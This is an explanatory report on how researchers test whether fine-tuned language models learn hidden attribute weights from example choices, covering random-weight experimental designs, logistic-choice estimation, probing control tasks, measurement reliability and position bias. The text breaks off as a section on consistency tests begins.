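# Do language models learn numerical preference weights from example choices, or fall back on common sense?

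## Attribute weights, choices and common-sense guesses

A language model is a neural network that computes which word or word fragment is likely to come next in a text. Developers train it on enormous amounts of writing, and can then train it further on something narrower, such as examples of choices. In one such setup, a program chooses between two condos thousands of times, using a rule that gives each attribute, such as price or noise level, a hidden numerical weight. The training data includes the pairs and the program's choices, but not the weights. The model then has to choose between condos that were not in the training data.

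A model that mostly chooses as the rule would may have learned something close to the hidden numbers. It may also have relied on what it already knew about people, who tend to like low prices and quiet rooms, in which case the examples taught it little. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, built an experiment that can distinguish these explanations, using OpenAI's GPT-4o and randomly drawn numbers. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, extended it to Qwen3 and Gemma-4, two model families whose internals anyone can inspect. Both groups mainly wanted to find out whether a model can accurately describe how it decides, which requires first measuring what the model has learned.

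Vera, an invented buyer, likes small condos with low ceilings, while most people want the reverse. The model is given only her choices, so it has to learn her taste from them.

### Utility as a weighted sum

Decision researchers usually describe a taste like Vera's with attribute weights. An attribute weight is a signed number: the sign gives the direction in which the attribute counts, and the size gives how much it counts. Multiplying each attribute of an option by its weight and adding up the results gives the option's weighted additive utility:

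U(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

Here x₁ to xₖ are the option's attributes and w₁ to wₖ are the weights. The chooser takes the option with the higher U.

Raw units would wreck the sum, since floor area runs to hundreds of square feet and ceiling height to about ten feet. Atkinson and colleagues therefore rescale every attribute to run from 0 to 1, by subtracting the lowest value in its range and dividing by the width of the range. A weight then has a plain meaning: it is the change in utility from one end of the range to the other. (It also depends on the range. Someone who widened the range of prices would need a larger price weight to describe the same taste.)

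Let Vera's weights be −40 for floor area, −100 for ceiling height and −20 for price, and offer her two condos.

| Attribute | Range | Condo A | Condo B | A, scaled | B, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor area (sq ft) | 400 to 1,400 | 1,150 | 650 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Ceiling height (ft) | 8 to 12 | 9 | 11 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Price (thousand dollars) | 200 to 600 | 300 | 400 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

For condo A the sum is (−40 × 0.75) + (−100 × 0.25) + (−20 × 0.25) = −60. For condo B it is (−40 × 0.25) + (−100 × 0.75) + (−20 × 0.50) = −95. Both totals are negative, but only the difference between them matters. Vera chooses A, which scores 35 higher. A has more floor space than she likes, but its low ceiling outweighs that.

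If only the ceiling weight changes, from −100 to −20, Vera still prefers low ceilings but cares much less about them. Condo A then scores −40 and condo B scores −35, so she takes B. Her choice switches at a ceiling weight of −30.

No weight changed sign in that example. A direction-only rule, which uses only whether each attribute is good or bad for Vera and weights them all equally, picks A in both cases and so gets the second one wrong. A learner can predict the switch only if it has some idea how large the weights are.

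The weighted sum is an idealised account of how people choose. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people choose between homes to rent, or between movies, that differed on nine attributes, and fitted several decision rules to each person's choices. The full weighted sum best described only 40% of them. The rest used shortcuts, such as looking at a single attribute. In the training experiments, the example choices always follow the weighted sum because a program computes it, but this doesn't show whether the trained model also computes something like a sum.

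### From utilities to probabilities

Choosers are rarely as regular as that program, least of all when two options are nearly level. The logistic choice rule allows for this by turning the difference in utility into a probability:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(U(A) − U(B)) / s))

For two options, statisticians also call this rule the Bradley–Terry model. The number s sets the amount of noise. With s = 20, Vera's margin of 35 gives her an 85% chance of taking A, and the margin of −5 after the change gives 44%. Equal utilities give 50%. As s shrinks towards zero, the rule returns to "always take the option with the higher utility". Doubling s and all the weights leaves every probability unchanged, so we can infer from choices only how large the weights are relative to each other and to the noise.

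Buchanan and Foster (2026) point out in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* that a model already follows this rule when it is forced to answer with one token (the unit of text it produces at each step), "A" or "B". The rule is therefore more than a convenient approximation for language models. The network computes a score for each possible token, and the standard procedure for drawing a token makes the odds of "A" over "B" equal to e^((score of A − score of B) / τ), where τ is a setting called temperature. The scores act as the utilities and the temperature as the noise. At a temperature of zero, the model always gives the answer with the higher score.

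This result covers only the last step, from scores to answer. It does not guarantee that the scores are a weighted sum of floor area, ceiling height and price, or that they depend on nothing else. When Buchanan and Foster tested twelve models on choices between investments, moving an option to a different place in the list could change its score. The models' rankings were fairly stable, but the strength of their preferences was less so. A researcher who estimates weights by fitting a logistic regression to a model's choices therefore gets a summary of its behaviour, and needs to check how accurate that summary is.

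### Two ways to learn from examples

Fine-tuning means continuing to train a finished network on new, usually narrower data. Each example pairs a prompt with the right answer, and training slightly adjusts the network's internal parameters to make that answer more probable. Engineers also call these parameters "weights", but there are billions of them and they are unrelated to attribute weights. The adjustments remain after training. When the trained model later chooses for Vera, its prompt does not include her earlier choices, so whatever it learned about her must be stored in the parameters. In this report, "preference training" means fine-tuning on example choices that never state the attribute weights, and the "starting model" is the model before that training.

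The other route is to leave the parameters unchanged, paste Vera's past choices into the prompt and ask what she would pick next. The model retains nothing from these examples after the conversation ends. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) studies a task of this sort. In each of five rounds, a model recommends one of three flights and is then told which one the user wanted. The user has hidden weights on departure time, duration, number of stops and price.

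Under probability theory, an ideal learner would start that task with a prior, which is a degree of belief in each possible set of weights before any evidence. After each choice, the learner multiplies its belief in each set by the probability that a user with those weights would have chosen that way, then rescales the beliefs so that they add up to one. In the first round the learner has no evidence, so its recommendation comes entirely from the prior.

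Results from finetuning may not hold for in-context learning, or vice versa. Lampinen and Chaudhry (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave models the same information by each method and found that in-context learning generalised more flexibly overall, though with exceptions.

### Why a correct prediction is ambiguous

In the earlier example, Vera chose condo A over condo B for its low ceiling, but A is also larger and cheaper. A model that has seen none of her choices might use the common-sense guess that buyers like space, high ceilings and low prices, with weights of, say, +70, +40 and −100. These weights give A a value of 37.5 and B a value of −2.5, so the model correctly predicts A, even though its weights are the opposite of Vera's preferences on two of the three attributes.

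Expectations like these, which a model holds before it sees any examples, are its common-sense prior. A single choice does little to correct them. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) point out in *From Weights to Words* that options usually differ in many ways at once, and that the choice does not reveal which difference drove it. Their example is a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. People assume that class size influenced the choice and that alphabetical order did not. Language models asked to explain a choice in words similarly give reasons that would be sensible for most people but wrong for Vera.

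Such guesses can predict real people's choices fairly well, according to *Agentic-Priors* (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, 2026). The researchers asked a language model to state a typical user's trade-offs, such as how much money an hour's shorter journey is worth, and converted the answers into attribute weights. The model saw no choices. In a survey of American car buyers who picked one of three vehicles, the guessed weights predicted 56.5% of the picks, against 33.6% for a prior that assumed nothing about what buyers like. A statistical model that the researchers fitted to the other 284 buyers' choices reached 64.0%, so common sense alone achieved about three quarters of that model's gain over the prior. Adding the buyer's age, income and other details lowered the accuracy of the guessed weights to 52.3%, which suggests that they were useful because they reflected knowledge of car buyers in general.

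The guesses beat the uninformed prior on all seven of their datasets, by between 5.5 and 30 percentage points. The largest gain somewhat overstates the method's benefit, because the uninformed prior did worse than chance on that dataset. They used Qwen3-32B, as Atkinson and colleagues did in their main experiments.

Something similar happens with written answers. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested models that score answers to questions. They used pairs in which one answer met a particular user's wishes and the other deliberately ignored them. Without any information about the user, the best model picked the answer that met the user's wishes up to 76% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The researchers attribute this partly to an overlap between personal wishes and what nearly everyone likes. Differences in general quality may also explain part of the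 result, since human raters scored the answers that ignored the user's wishes at 4.3 to 4.6 out of 5 for helpfulness, and the others at 4.9 to 5.0.

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) measured models' common-sense priors as numerical weights. They told three models to shop for "a typical person" in a mock online store, randomly varied prices, ratings and review counts, and estimated a weight for each. All three models weighted price negatively and ratings and reviews positively, but the sizes of the weights differed a good deal. For a product with a 10% chance of selection, an extra tenth of a star raised the chance to 15.4% with Claude Sonnet 4 and to 20.3% with GPT-4.1. Common sense seems to determine whether each weight is positive or negative but to leave its size fairly open.

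That matters because a learner can predict well when its weights have the right directions but inaccurate sizes. The psychologist Dawes argued in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* that weighted sums with unoptimised weights often predict nearly as well as sums with the best ones. So a model may drop its common-sense prior and learn from the examples that Vera likes low ceilings, yet learn very little about how much she likes them.

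A pair of condos is more informative when the buyer's choice differs from the common-sense guess. Given two condos at the same price, Vera chooses a small one with a low ceiling over a large one with a high ceiling, while a model that relies on common sense predicts the large one. Such disagreements are rare with ordinary buyers, but Plunkett and colleagues made them common by drawing the weights at random, so that a buyer was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones.

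### Target, learned, reported and native weights

Percentages of correct predictions mix all this together, so the experiments compare lists of weights. For Vera, the lists might look like this (the numbers are invented).

| Attribute | Target | Learned | Reported | Native |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor area | −40 | −25 | −10 | +70 |
| Ceiling height | −100 | −100 | −70 | +40 |
| Price | −20 | −45 | −60 | −100 |

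Target weights are the hidden numbers that generated the training choices. Learned weights are the numbers the trained model acts on, which researchers estimate from its choices between new condos. Reported weights are the numbers the model states when asked for them in a separate conversation, where it cannot see its earlier choices. Native weights are the numbers a model uses for a kind of choice it has had no preference training on. In Vera's case, researchers estimate them from the starting model's choices.

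Comparing learned with target weights shows whether the model learned the numbers. The usual measure is a correlation, which is 1 when two lists rise and fall in exact proportion and near 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation between learned and target weights is the choice fit, and for Vera it is 0.88. (Three attributes are far too few for a serious estimate. The two main studies use five attributes for each of 100 fictional characters.)

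Comparing the learned weights with the native weights shows how much the model still relies on common sense after training. In the table, the learned weights for floor area and price are both off target in the direction of the native weights. This pattern suggests leftover common sense more than random error, though it could arise by chance with a single buyer.

Report accuracy, here 0.81, is the correlation between the reported and learned weights, and it measures how well the model describes what it does. The correlation between the reported and target weights is only 0.42, because the model learned Vera's taste imperfectly and then described what it had learned imperfectly.

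Report accuracy is also ambiguous evidence of learning. Atkinson and colleagues found that, without any preference training, all but the very smallest Qwen3 models reported weights that matched their own choices better than chance, and the match improved with model size. They suspect that common sense shaped both the choices and the reports. A model could therefore describe its choices for Vera quite accurately without having learned anything about her.

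## How random weights defeat guessing

### Building the training examples

To train a model on many tastes at once, Plunkett and colleagues had GPT-4o and another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, generate 100 characters, each with a different kind of purchase to make (Macbeth wants a condo, Thor a refrigerator) and five numerical attributes for that purchase. The researchers then lightly edited the list by hand.

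For each character, the researchers drew five random weights, with every value between −100 and +100 equally likely. They drew all 500 weights at the start and kept them fixed.

A program then made each character's choices. For each choice, it rescaled the attributes of two options, calculated each option's weighted sum and recorded the letter of the option with the higher sum. Fifty choices for each of 100 characters gave 5,000 training examples.

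One of the prompts casts the model as Jason Bourne, the fictional spy, who is shopping for a central vacuum system. According to the prompt, the model's job is to make hypothetical decisions for different characters, and it must choose between two listed systems by answering with only the letter A or B. The first three columns below come from that prompt. The ranges and both sets of weights are invented to show how the program would reach an answer.

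| Attribute | System A | System B | Range | Scaled difference (A − B) | Common-sense weight | Random weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suction power (air watts) | 597 | 926 | 300 to 1,000 | −0.47 | +100 | −35 |
| Noise (decibels) | 68 | 65 | 55 to 75 | +0.15 | −60 | +80 |
| Dirt capacity (gallons) | 5 | 3 | 2 to 7 | +0.40 | +40 | −10 |
| Hose reach (feet) | 45 | 31 | 25 to 60 | +0.40 | +50 | +60 |
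| Filtration (percent) | 97 | 95 | 90 to 100 | +0.20 | +60 | −90 |

Multiplying each difference by its weight and adding the results gives −8 with the common-sense weights, so an ordinary buyer would narrowly prefer B. The random weights give +30, so the right answer is A for this Bourne, who likes a weak, noisy vacuum with a long hose. The training example contains only the prompt and the letter A, without the margin or any hint that the hose contributed more than the noise.

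Atkinson and colleagues use almost the same prompt, and one of their examples is more lopsided. Prometheus is choosing between two hotels, and the first is closer to the city centre, larger, quieter, newer and better rated. Nearly any guest would take it, but under random weights Prometheus is as likely to want the second. Such pairs occur because the attribute values are random too. If each attribute is equally likely to favour either option, one option will look better on all five in about one pair in 16. Drawing the values independently also avoids a problem with real markets, where better hotels usually cost more and it is hard to tell a taste for comfort from a willingness to pay.

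### Why a fixed guess averages zero

Suppose someone guesses all 500 weights before seeing any of the characters' choices. They can use anything they like, including the attribute names, the plots of the Bourne films and vacuum reviews. Call the list of guesses g and the list of target weights w.

Now reverse the sign of every target weight, which gives the list −w. The range runs equally far on either side of zero, so the draw was exactly as likely to produce −w as w. Reversing the signs also reverses the correlation with the guess:

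r(g, −w) = −r(g, w)

Every list of weights on which the guess does well is therefore paired with an equally likely list on which it does equally badly. Averaged over all possible draws, the two cancel:

E[r(g, w)] = 0

The same holds for choices. Flipping the sign of all of Bourne's weights reverses every one of his choices, so a fixed guess gets half of them right on average.

The argument requires only that the weights are drawn symmetrically around zero, without regard to what each attribute means. The guesser's ability makes no difference, so the result applies equally to GPT-4o and a much larger model. Memory doesn't help either, because nobody had written these weights down before the experiment.

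Because the signs of the weights are random, knowing that Bourne likes noise does not help a model predict whether he likes suction. Giving every character the opposite of the usual tastes would have been simpler, and would also have exposed a model that relied on common sense. But a model could then have learned the whole data set from one rule, "prefer the opposite", and applied it to attributes whose weights it had never worked out. Weights that a person or a language model made up might contain similar patterns by accident.

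Random weights also affect what a model has to learn in training. A model trained on ordinary buyers, such as the American car buyers in the previous section, could do fairly well without changing its common-sense expectations much. With Plunkett and colleagues' data, a model that relied on common sense would get about half of the training examples wrong, so it would have to learn something about the characters to do better.

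### How much luck to expect

Zero is the average over all possible draws, but the researchers made only one, and a guess can be lucky. When n weights come from a draw like this, the correlation between them and a fixed guess has a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 1), which is very close to 1/√n when n is large. (The standard deviation measures the typical distance from the average.)

For 500 random weights, the correlation a guess gets by luck has a standard deviation of about 0.045. A guess would exceed 0.09 in roughly one draw in 40 and would almost never reach 0.15, so a correlation of 0.5 or 0.8 across all the characters can't be luck.

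For a single character with five random weights, the correlation between a guess and the true weights has a standard deviation of 0.5. Any given guess will correlate above 0.8 with the weights of roughly one character in 20. An experiment on Jason Bourne alone would therefore show very little, even if the model's weights matched his closely. This is the main reason for using so many characters.

Plunkett and colleagues compute one correlation across all 500 weights, while Atkinson and colleagues compute a correlation for each character and average them. The average over 100 characters has a chance spread of 0.5/√100, or 0.05, so chance affects the two methods about equally. In some experiments, Atkinson and colleagues saved time by testing only 32 of the characters, which raises the spread to about 0.09, still small compared with the correlations they were looking for.

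Each weight has an even chance of having the sign most people would expect, so all five do for one character in 32, or about three of the 100. Another 16 or so differ from common sense on just one attribute. A model could predict many of these characters' choices without learning anything, so results from them alone would be misleading. The random draw balances them with about as many characters who go against common sense on four or five attributes.

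### Other ways to draw the weights

Atkinson and colleagues start from the same uniform draw, then scale each character's five weights so that the largest in absolute value becomes 100 or −100, and round to whole numbers. Bourne's invented weights of −35, +80, −10, +60 and −90 would become −39, +89, −11, +67 and −100.

Apart from the effects of rounding, rescaling each character's weights so that the largest is 100 changes none of the choices, because multiplying all the weights by the same positive number leaves the better option ahead. It does change the target weights used to score the model. Choices reveal only relative sizes, so a model cannot infer that Bourne's largest weight was 90 and not 100, yet in the original draw such differences count in the correlation. Their effect is tiny, since a model that learned every ratio perfectly and gave each character a largest weight of 100 would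 still have a correlation of 0.986 with the unscaled targets. Rescaling also guarantees that every character cares strongly about something, whereas in the original draw about one in 32 has no weight larger than 50. The signs stay random, so the argument about guessing is unaffected.

A coarser method is to allow only a few values. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, give each simulated flight buyer four weights from the set −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. This allows 624 different buyers, excluding the one who is indifferent to everything, which is few enough for a program to calculate exactly what an ideal learner should believe after each choice. They test models on all 624, so every buyer is matched by another with all the signs reversed. A fixed guess therefore averages exactly zero, with no random sampling of buyers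 to skew the result.

The disadvantage of a grid is that it is a weaker test of whether a model knows the sizes of the weights. A learner who knew only whether each attribute was good, bad or irrelevant to a buyer would have a correlation of 0.95 with the grid weights. With uniform weights, a learner who knew every direction but nothing about the sizes would have a correlation of 0.87. That is still high, and random signs don't lower it because they only stop a model from guessing the directions.

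### Random labels in the study of probes

Researchers who study the insides of language models were already using randomness in a similar way. They train probes, small models that predict some property, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, from a network's internal activity. A probe may succeed by finding information the network had computed, or by learning the task from its own training examples.

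In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same 45 tags used for parts of speech, and kept that label wherever the word appeared. The labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can reproduce them only by memorising which word has which label. Using ELMo, an early language model, they compared each probe's accuracy on the real tags with its accuracy on the random ones.

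| Probe | Real tags | Random labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are about equally accurate on the real tags, but the one with a hidden layer could memorise random labels almost as accurately, so its success is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's accuracy on real tags and on random labels its selectivity.

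Researchers want a preference-trained model to succeed on random weights, because only the examples could have taught it those weights. In a probing experiment, success on a random task is a warning, because it shows how much the probe can do without the network's knowledge of grammar.

Each word keeps its random label across examples, and each character keeps his five random weights. Hewitt and Liang contrast this with earlier experiments that gave every example its own random label. If Plunkett and colleagues had tossed a coin for each of the 5,000 choices, a model would have had no rule to apply to a new pair of vacuums, and the training could only have tested its memory of pairs it had already seen.

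*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random control tasks may be rather trivial, since the best strategy is to memorise a table of words and guess the most common label for any word not in it. The preference experiments partly avoid this objection. A table of remembered answers doesn't help with a new pair of options, so the model needs something that works like weights. But the objection still holds across characters, because Bourne's weights reveal nothing about Thor's, and no learner could predict the choices of a character missing from the training data. The experiment therefore tests whether a model can learn 500 unrelated numbers, which is a narrower skill than learning about buyers in general.

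Another criticism of random labels is that accuracy on them depends on the network as well as the probe. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), this accuracy dropped substantially when the probes read from a network with random parameters. Something similar probably applies to choice fit. The starting model can't know Bourne's weights, but how well it learns will depend partly on how well it can already read quantities from a list and compare them.

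Researchers still use control tasks, and some now design them to test for a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tested whether a probe for predicting success from a model's internal states might only be detecting each state's position in the sequence, since some positions have higher success rates. The researchers shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, which kept each position's success rate but made the labels otherwise random. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones. Tsvilodub and colleagues also ran control tasks on the probes they used to look for beliefs about flight buyers, and found the probes selective.

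A targeted version would also work for preferences. If every weight had its usual sign and only the sizes were random, a model could guess the signs using common sense, and any further improvement would have to come from learning the sizes.

### What random weights leave open

Nobody can guess the target weights, but if training stops too early, the learned weights may still partly reflect common sense. Suppose a model's learned weights are three parts target to one part native, where the two lists are unrelated and have a similar spread. The choice fit would be 0.95, which looks excellent, but the learned weights would still have a correlation of 0.32 with the native weights. Plunkett and colleagues checked for this by also asking the starting models their questions about weights.

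The characters' tastes are also much simpler than real ones. Under a weighted sum, each extra foot of hose is worth the same to Bourne, whether it takes him to the top of the stairs or well past it. He can't like one room temperature better than anything warmer or colder, and he can't mind noise only when the suction is weak. Qiu and colleagues call their simulated buyers highly simplified, and point out that people don't always choose what suits them best and may change their minds over time. Atkinson and colleagues leave open whether their findings extend beyond linear preferences over five attributes.

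The prompt also makes the task easier by listing exactly the attributes that matter and giving each one as a number with a unit. By contrast, someone learning a friend's taste in condos has to work out which features the friend noticed.

Some of the model's prior knowledge still applies under this design. A model may already expect that a buyer who likes a little more of something will like a lot more of it, and that the buyer's tastes won't change between choices. Both expectations are true of all 100 characters and probably make each character's weights easier to learn from only 50 choices.

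## Estimating a model's weights from its choices

Nobody can open a trained model and read off a list of attribute weights, so researchers work backwards from what it chooses. Plunkett and colleagues gave each trained model 50 new pairs of options per character, 5,000 in all. Each pair went into a separate conversation, so the model could not see its earlier answers. For each pair they calculated five differences, one per attribute:

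dᵢ = (aᵢ − bᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ)

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the values of attribute i for options A and B, and maxᵢ and minᵢ are the ends of its range. A difference of +0.5 on floor area means A is larger by half the range. A logistic regression then finds the weights that make the model's choices most probable under the logistic choice rule. Economists use the same method on people. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) explains that the estimated weights can also predict later choices, such as whether someone will buy a sedan, an SUV or an electric car.

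### What one choice rules out

Suppose a model has learned Vera's weights for floor area and ceiling height exactly (−40 and −100). A researcher who doesn't know this offers the model pairs of equally priced condos. In the first pair, condo A has more floor space and a lower ceiling, each by half its range, and the model chooses A. Vera may like space, dislike high ceilings, or both, so the researcher learns only that her floor weight is greater than her ceiling weight.

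| Pair | Floor difference (A − B) | Ceiling difference (A − B) | Choice | What the researcher knows so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.5 | −0.5 | A | Floor weight is above ceiling weight |
| 2 | +0.6 | −0.1 | B | Both are negative; ceiling weight is 1 to 6 times floor weight |
| 3 | +0.6 | −0.2 | B | Ceiling weight is 1 to 3 times floor weight |
| 4 | +0.4 | −0.2 | A | Ceiling weight is 2 to 3 times floor weight |

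The true ratio is 2.5. The second choice requires the floor weight to be less than a sixth of the ceiling weight. Since the floor weight is also greater than the ceiling weight, both must be negative.

A fifth pair in which one condo was both smaller and lower would add no information, since Vera would take that condo under any weights not yet ruled out. Close choices are the most informative. Buchanan and Foster make the same point for logistic regression, where the information in a yes-or-no choice is proportional to p(1 − p), with p the probability of choosing A, and is therefore largest when p is 50%. In random pairs, one option is often clearly better for the character, so many of a character's 50 choices reveal little about the weights.

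Strict elimination also fails if even one of the model's choices doesn't fit the others, because no weights are left. Logistic regression treats such a choice as unlikely but not impossible.

### Two published estimators

| | Plunkett and colleagues | Atkinson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| New choices per character | 50 | 16 |
| Input to the regression | The letter chosen | The probabilities of "A" and "B" |
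| Constant term | Included by default in their software | None |
| Pull towards zero | Standard normal prior on each weight | L2 penalty |

Atkinson and colleagues point out that a choice the model makes with 98% probability carries more information about its preferences than one it makes with 52%, though both come out as "A". They therefore use the probabilities, known as soft labels, instead of the letter alone. Their software accepts only yes-or-no answers, so they enter each pair twice, once as a choice of A and once as a choice of B, and count each entry in proportion to the probability of that choice.

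If the model's log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of A over B) were exactly a weighted sum of the five differences, each probability would give an equation, and five well-chosen pairs would be enough to find all five weights. A letter gives only an inequality, like those in Vera's table, so 16 probabilities can be more informative than 50 letters. But this advantage should shrink with training. The training examples always give the better option as the answer, even when its lead is narrow, so a model that learns them well becomes nearly certain about most pairs. The regression treats 99.9% and 99.99% almost alike.

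Both estimators also shrink the weights towards zero, which is necessary when a model is very consistent. If a set of weights explains every choice, doubling them all makes those choices more probable still, so plain logistic regression would keep increasing the weights without limit. Plunkett and colleagues use a standard normal prior, which treats weights far from zero as unlikely. Atkinson and colleagues subtract half the sum of the squared weights from the measure of fit. These two forms of shrinkage are equivalent, because the logarithm of a standard normal density is a constant minus half the squared weight.

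The penalty shrinks the weights less when there is more data. If a model always picks the lower value of a single attribute, and the options always differ by half the attribute's range, the estimated weight is −2.1 after 16 yes-or-no choices and −3.6 after 50, though the model's behaviour is the same. Atkinson and colleagues deal with this by rescaling each character's estimates so that the largest in magnitude is 100 or −100, as they do with the target weights.

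(Shrinkage is also a reason to divide by the range first. A price weight per dollar is so small that the penalty would hardly touch it, while a price weight per million dollars would shrink a great deal.)

Estimates can shrink towards something more informative than zero. Wojtowicz and colleagues shrank theirs towards a small set of preference dimensions that they could describe in words. This improved predictions of people's held-out choices in experiments on moral dilemmas and movies, each with about 450 participants.

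### What choices can and cannot identify

Choices reveal only the relative sizes of the weights, so the estimates are best read as ratios. The ratio of two weights describes the trade-off between two attributes, and when one attribute is price, economists call this ratio willingness to pay.

Vera's target price weight is −20 over a range of $400,000, so each point of utility is worth $20,000. Her floor weight is −40 over 1,000 square feet, so each square foot less adds 0.04 points. She would therefore pay $800 to have one square foot less.

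Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, estimated such trade-offs for models booking hotel rooms. They offered each model 240 pairs of rooms, fitted a logistic choice model to its choices and divided each coefficient by the price coefficient, after adjusting for units. The last column gives the results of an earlier study of human guests in Hong Kong.

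| Attribute | GPT-4o: coefficient | GPT-4o: HK$ | Gemini 3.1 Pro: coefficient | Gemini 3.1 Pro: HK$ | People: HK$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | −3.12 | | −13.25 | | |
| Hotel club access | 3.72 | 1,349 | 9.94 | 849 | 437 |
| Free cancellation | 1.96 | 712 | 5.14 | 439 | 122 |
| Harbour view | 0.32 | 116 | 3.09 | 264 | 771 |

Comparing raw coefficients between two models, or between a model before and after training, can be misleading. Gemini's coefficient for club access is more than twice GPT-4o's, but its choices imply a lower willingness to pay for access. All of Gemini's coefficients are larger because its choices follow the attributes more closely.

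Ratios become unstable when the price weight is close to zero. When the prompt described a business traveller whose company pays for everything, Gemini's estimated willingness to pay for club access was HK$92,562, although no room cost more than HK$3,200. Reusens and colleagues reasonably treat a preference for higher prices as a sign that their method has failed, but such a preference may be correct for Plunkett and colleagues' characters, whose weights are random. The main experiments compare whole lists of weights, which avoids dividing by the price weight.

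Which attribute matters more also depends on the size of the differences being compared. GPT-4o's choices imply a value of about HK$11 for each extra floor of height and HK$116 for the view. But the rooms were on floors 10 to 26, and the full 16-floor difference is worth HK$169, more than the view.

If two attributes always move together, researchers cannot recover their separate weights. A buyer who only ever sees large condos with high ceilings and small ones with low ceilings reveals only how she feels about the combination. Buchanan and Foster addressed this by using an algorithm to select 680 pairs of investments, from a pool of 13,596, whose differences in return and risk were large and as unrelated as possible. Drawing attribute values independently also makes the differences uncorrelated on average, but in a small sample they can still be correlated by chance. The correlation between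 two attributes' differences will typically be about 0.14, positive or negative, among 50 random pairs and about 0.25 among 16.

### Measurement noise and the ceiling on correlations

Estimates from a few dozen choices contain error, which lowers any correlation calculated from them. Statisticians describe the error by a reliability, the share of the variation in the estimates that reflects real differences in the underlying weights. The psychologist Charles Spearman worked out the consequence in 1904:

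r_observed = r_true × √(reliability₁ × reliability₂)

Suppose a model's learned and reported weights have a true correlation of 0.70, and researchers measure the learned weights with a reliability of 0.90 and the reported weights with a reliability of 0.80. Measurement error multiplies the correlation by the square root of 0.90 × 0.80, or about 0.85, so the researchers will observe a correlation of about 0.59. If they know both reliabilities, they can divide by 0.85 to recover the true correlation. Without this correction, even a model that reported its weights perfectly would show a correlation of only about 0.85.

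For choice fit, only one of the lists is noisy, because the researchers know the target weights exactly. The ceiling is therefore the square root of the learned weights' reliability. Neither of the two main studies reports that reliability, but a rough calculation gives an idea of it. If a model had learned every weight perfectly and never made a mistake, the crudest way to estimate its weights would be to average the differences between the chosen and rejected options. With random pairs, those estimates would correlate with the true weights at about 0.94 after 50 choices and about 0.85 after 16. Logistic regression should do somewhat better, and soft labels should improve the estimates further. Even so, GPT-4o's choice fit of 0.84 probably understates what it learned.

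A split-half check would replace this guesswork with a measurement. The researchers would divide each character's 50 choices into two sets of 25, estimate the weights from each set, and correlate the two lists of estimates across all the characters. In the rough calculation above, this correlation, r, would be about 0.80. Each half contains only half the data, so the standard correction, 2r/(1 + r), gives a reliability of 0.89 for the full set. The square root of 0.89 is the 0.94 from before.

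Reusens and colleagues ran a related check by presenting the same 240 pairs again with the two rooms swapped. GPT-4o's willingness to pay for club access was fairly stable, at HK$1,349 and then HK$1,473, but for the view it rose from HK$116 to HK$365. The small weights were much less certain than the large ones. Swapping the rooms can also reveal an error that a split-half check would miss because it affects both halves equally.

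### Preference for the first option

Many models favour an option because of its position or its letter. Reusens and colleagues excluded four smaller models partly for this reason, and one of them, Llama 3.2 3B, picked the first room every time.

The problem isn't limited to very small or old models. Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues (2026), in *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems*, had Qwen3.5 models play a patient, a physician or an operations manager and choose between ways of running an emergency department that differed in waiting time and opening hours. The choices depended largely on which option came first. Only two of the six combinations of model and role showed evidence that knowing the waiting times and hours improved predictions for new pairs. A regression on the choices from the other four would still produce a weight for waiting time, but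 its output wouldn't show that the weight meant very little.

A constant term in the regression can account for a consistent bias towards option A. Without one, as in Atkinson and colleagues' estimator, the bias tends to cancel out over many random pairs, but with only 16 pairs, some of it may remain in the estimated weights.

Asking about each pair in both orders removes position bias more directly. Suppose the log-odds of "A" over "B" are 1.5 when condo X is option A, and 0.5 when condo Y is. Buchanan and Foster take half the difference between the two numbers, which gives a preference of 0.5 for condo X, even though the model answers "A" both times. The remaining 1.0 of the 1.5 is the bias toward option A. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) also replaces A and B with two letters drawn at random for each comparison and varies the wording of the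 prompt.

Position matters most when the options are close. Buchanan and Foster counted how often seven models with public weights picked the same slot in both orders, which means that position had decided the answer. This never happened when one investment had both a higher return and a lower risk, but it happened in 14% of pairs with a real trade-off and in 42% of pairs that the model should have found equally good. Unfortunately, close pairs are also the most informative about the sizes of the weights. When models were allowed to reason before answering, the position effect grew in all four models they tried, and in one of them it also switched direction.

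### Three tests of consistency

Buchanan and Foster tested twelve models, including the same versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini that Plunkett and colleagues trained, and the larger Gemma-4 model that Atkinson and colleagues used. Three of Buchanan and Foster's tests are directly relevant to whether a list of weights can describe a model's choices. Each gives a score from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect.

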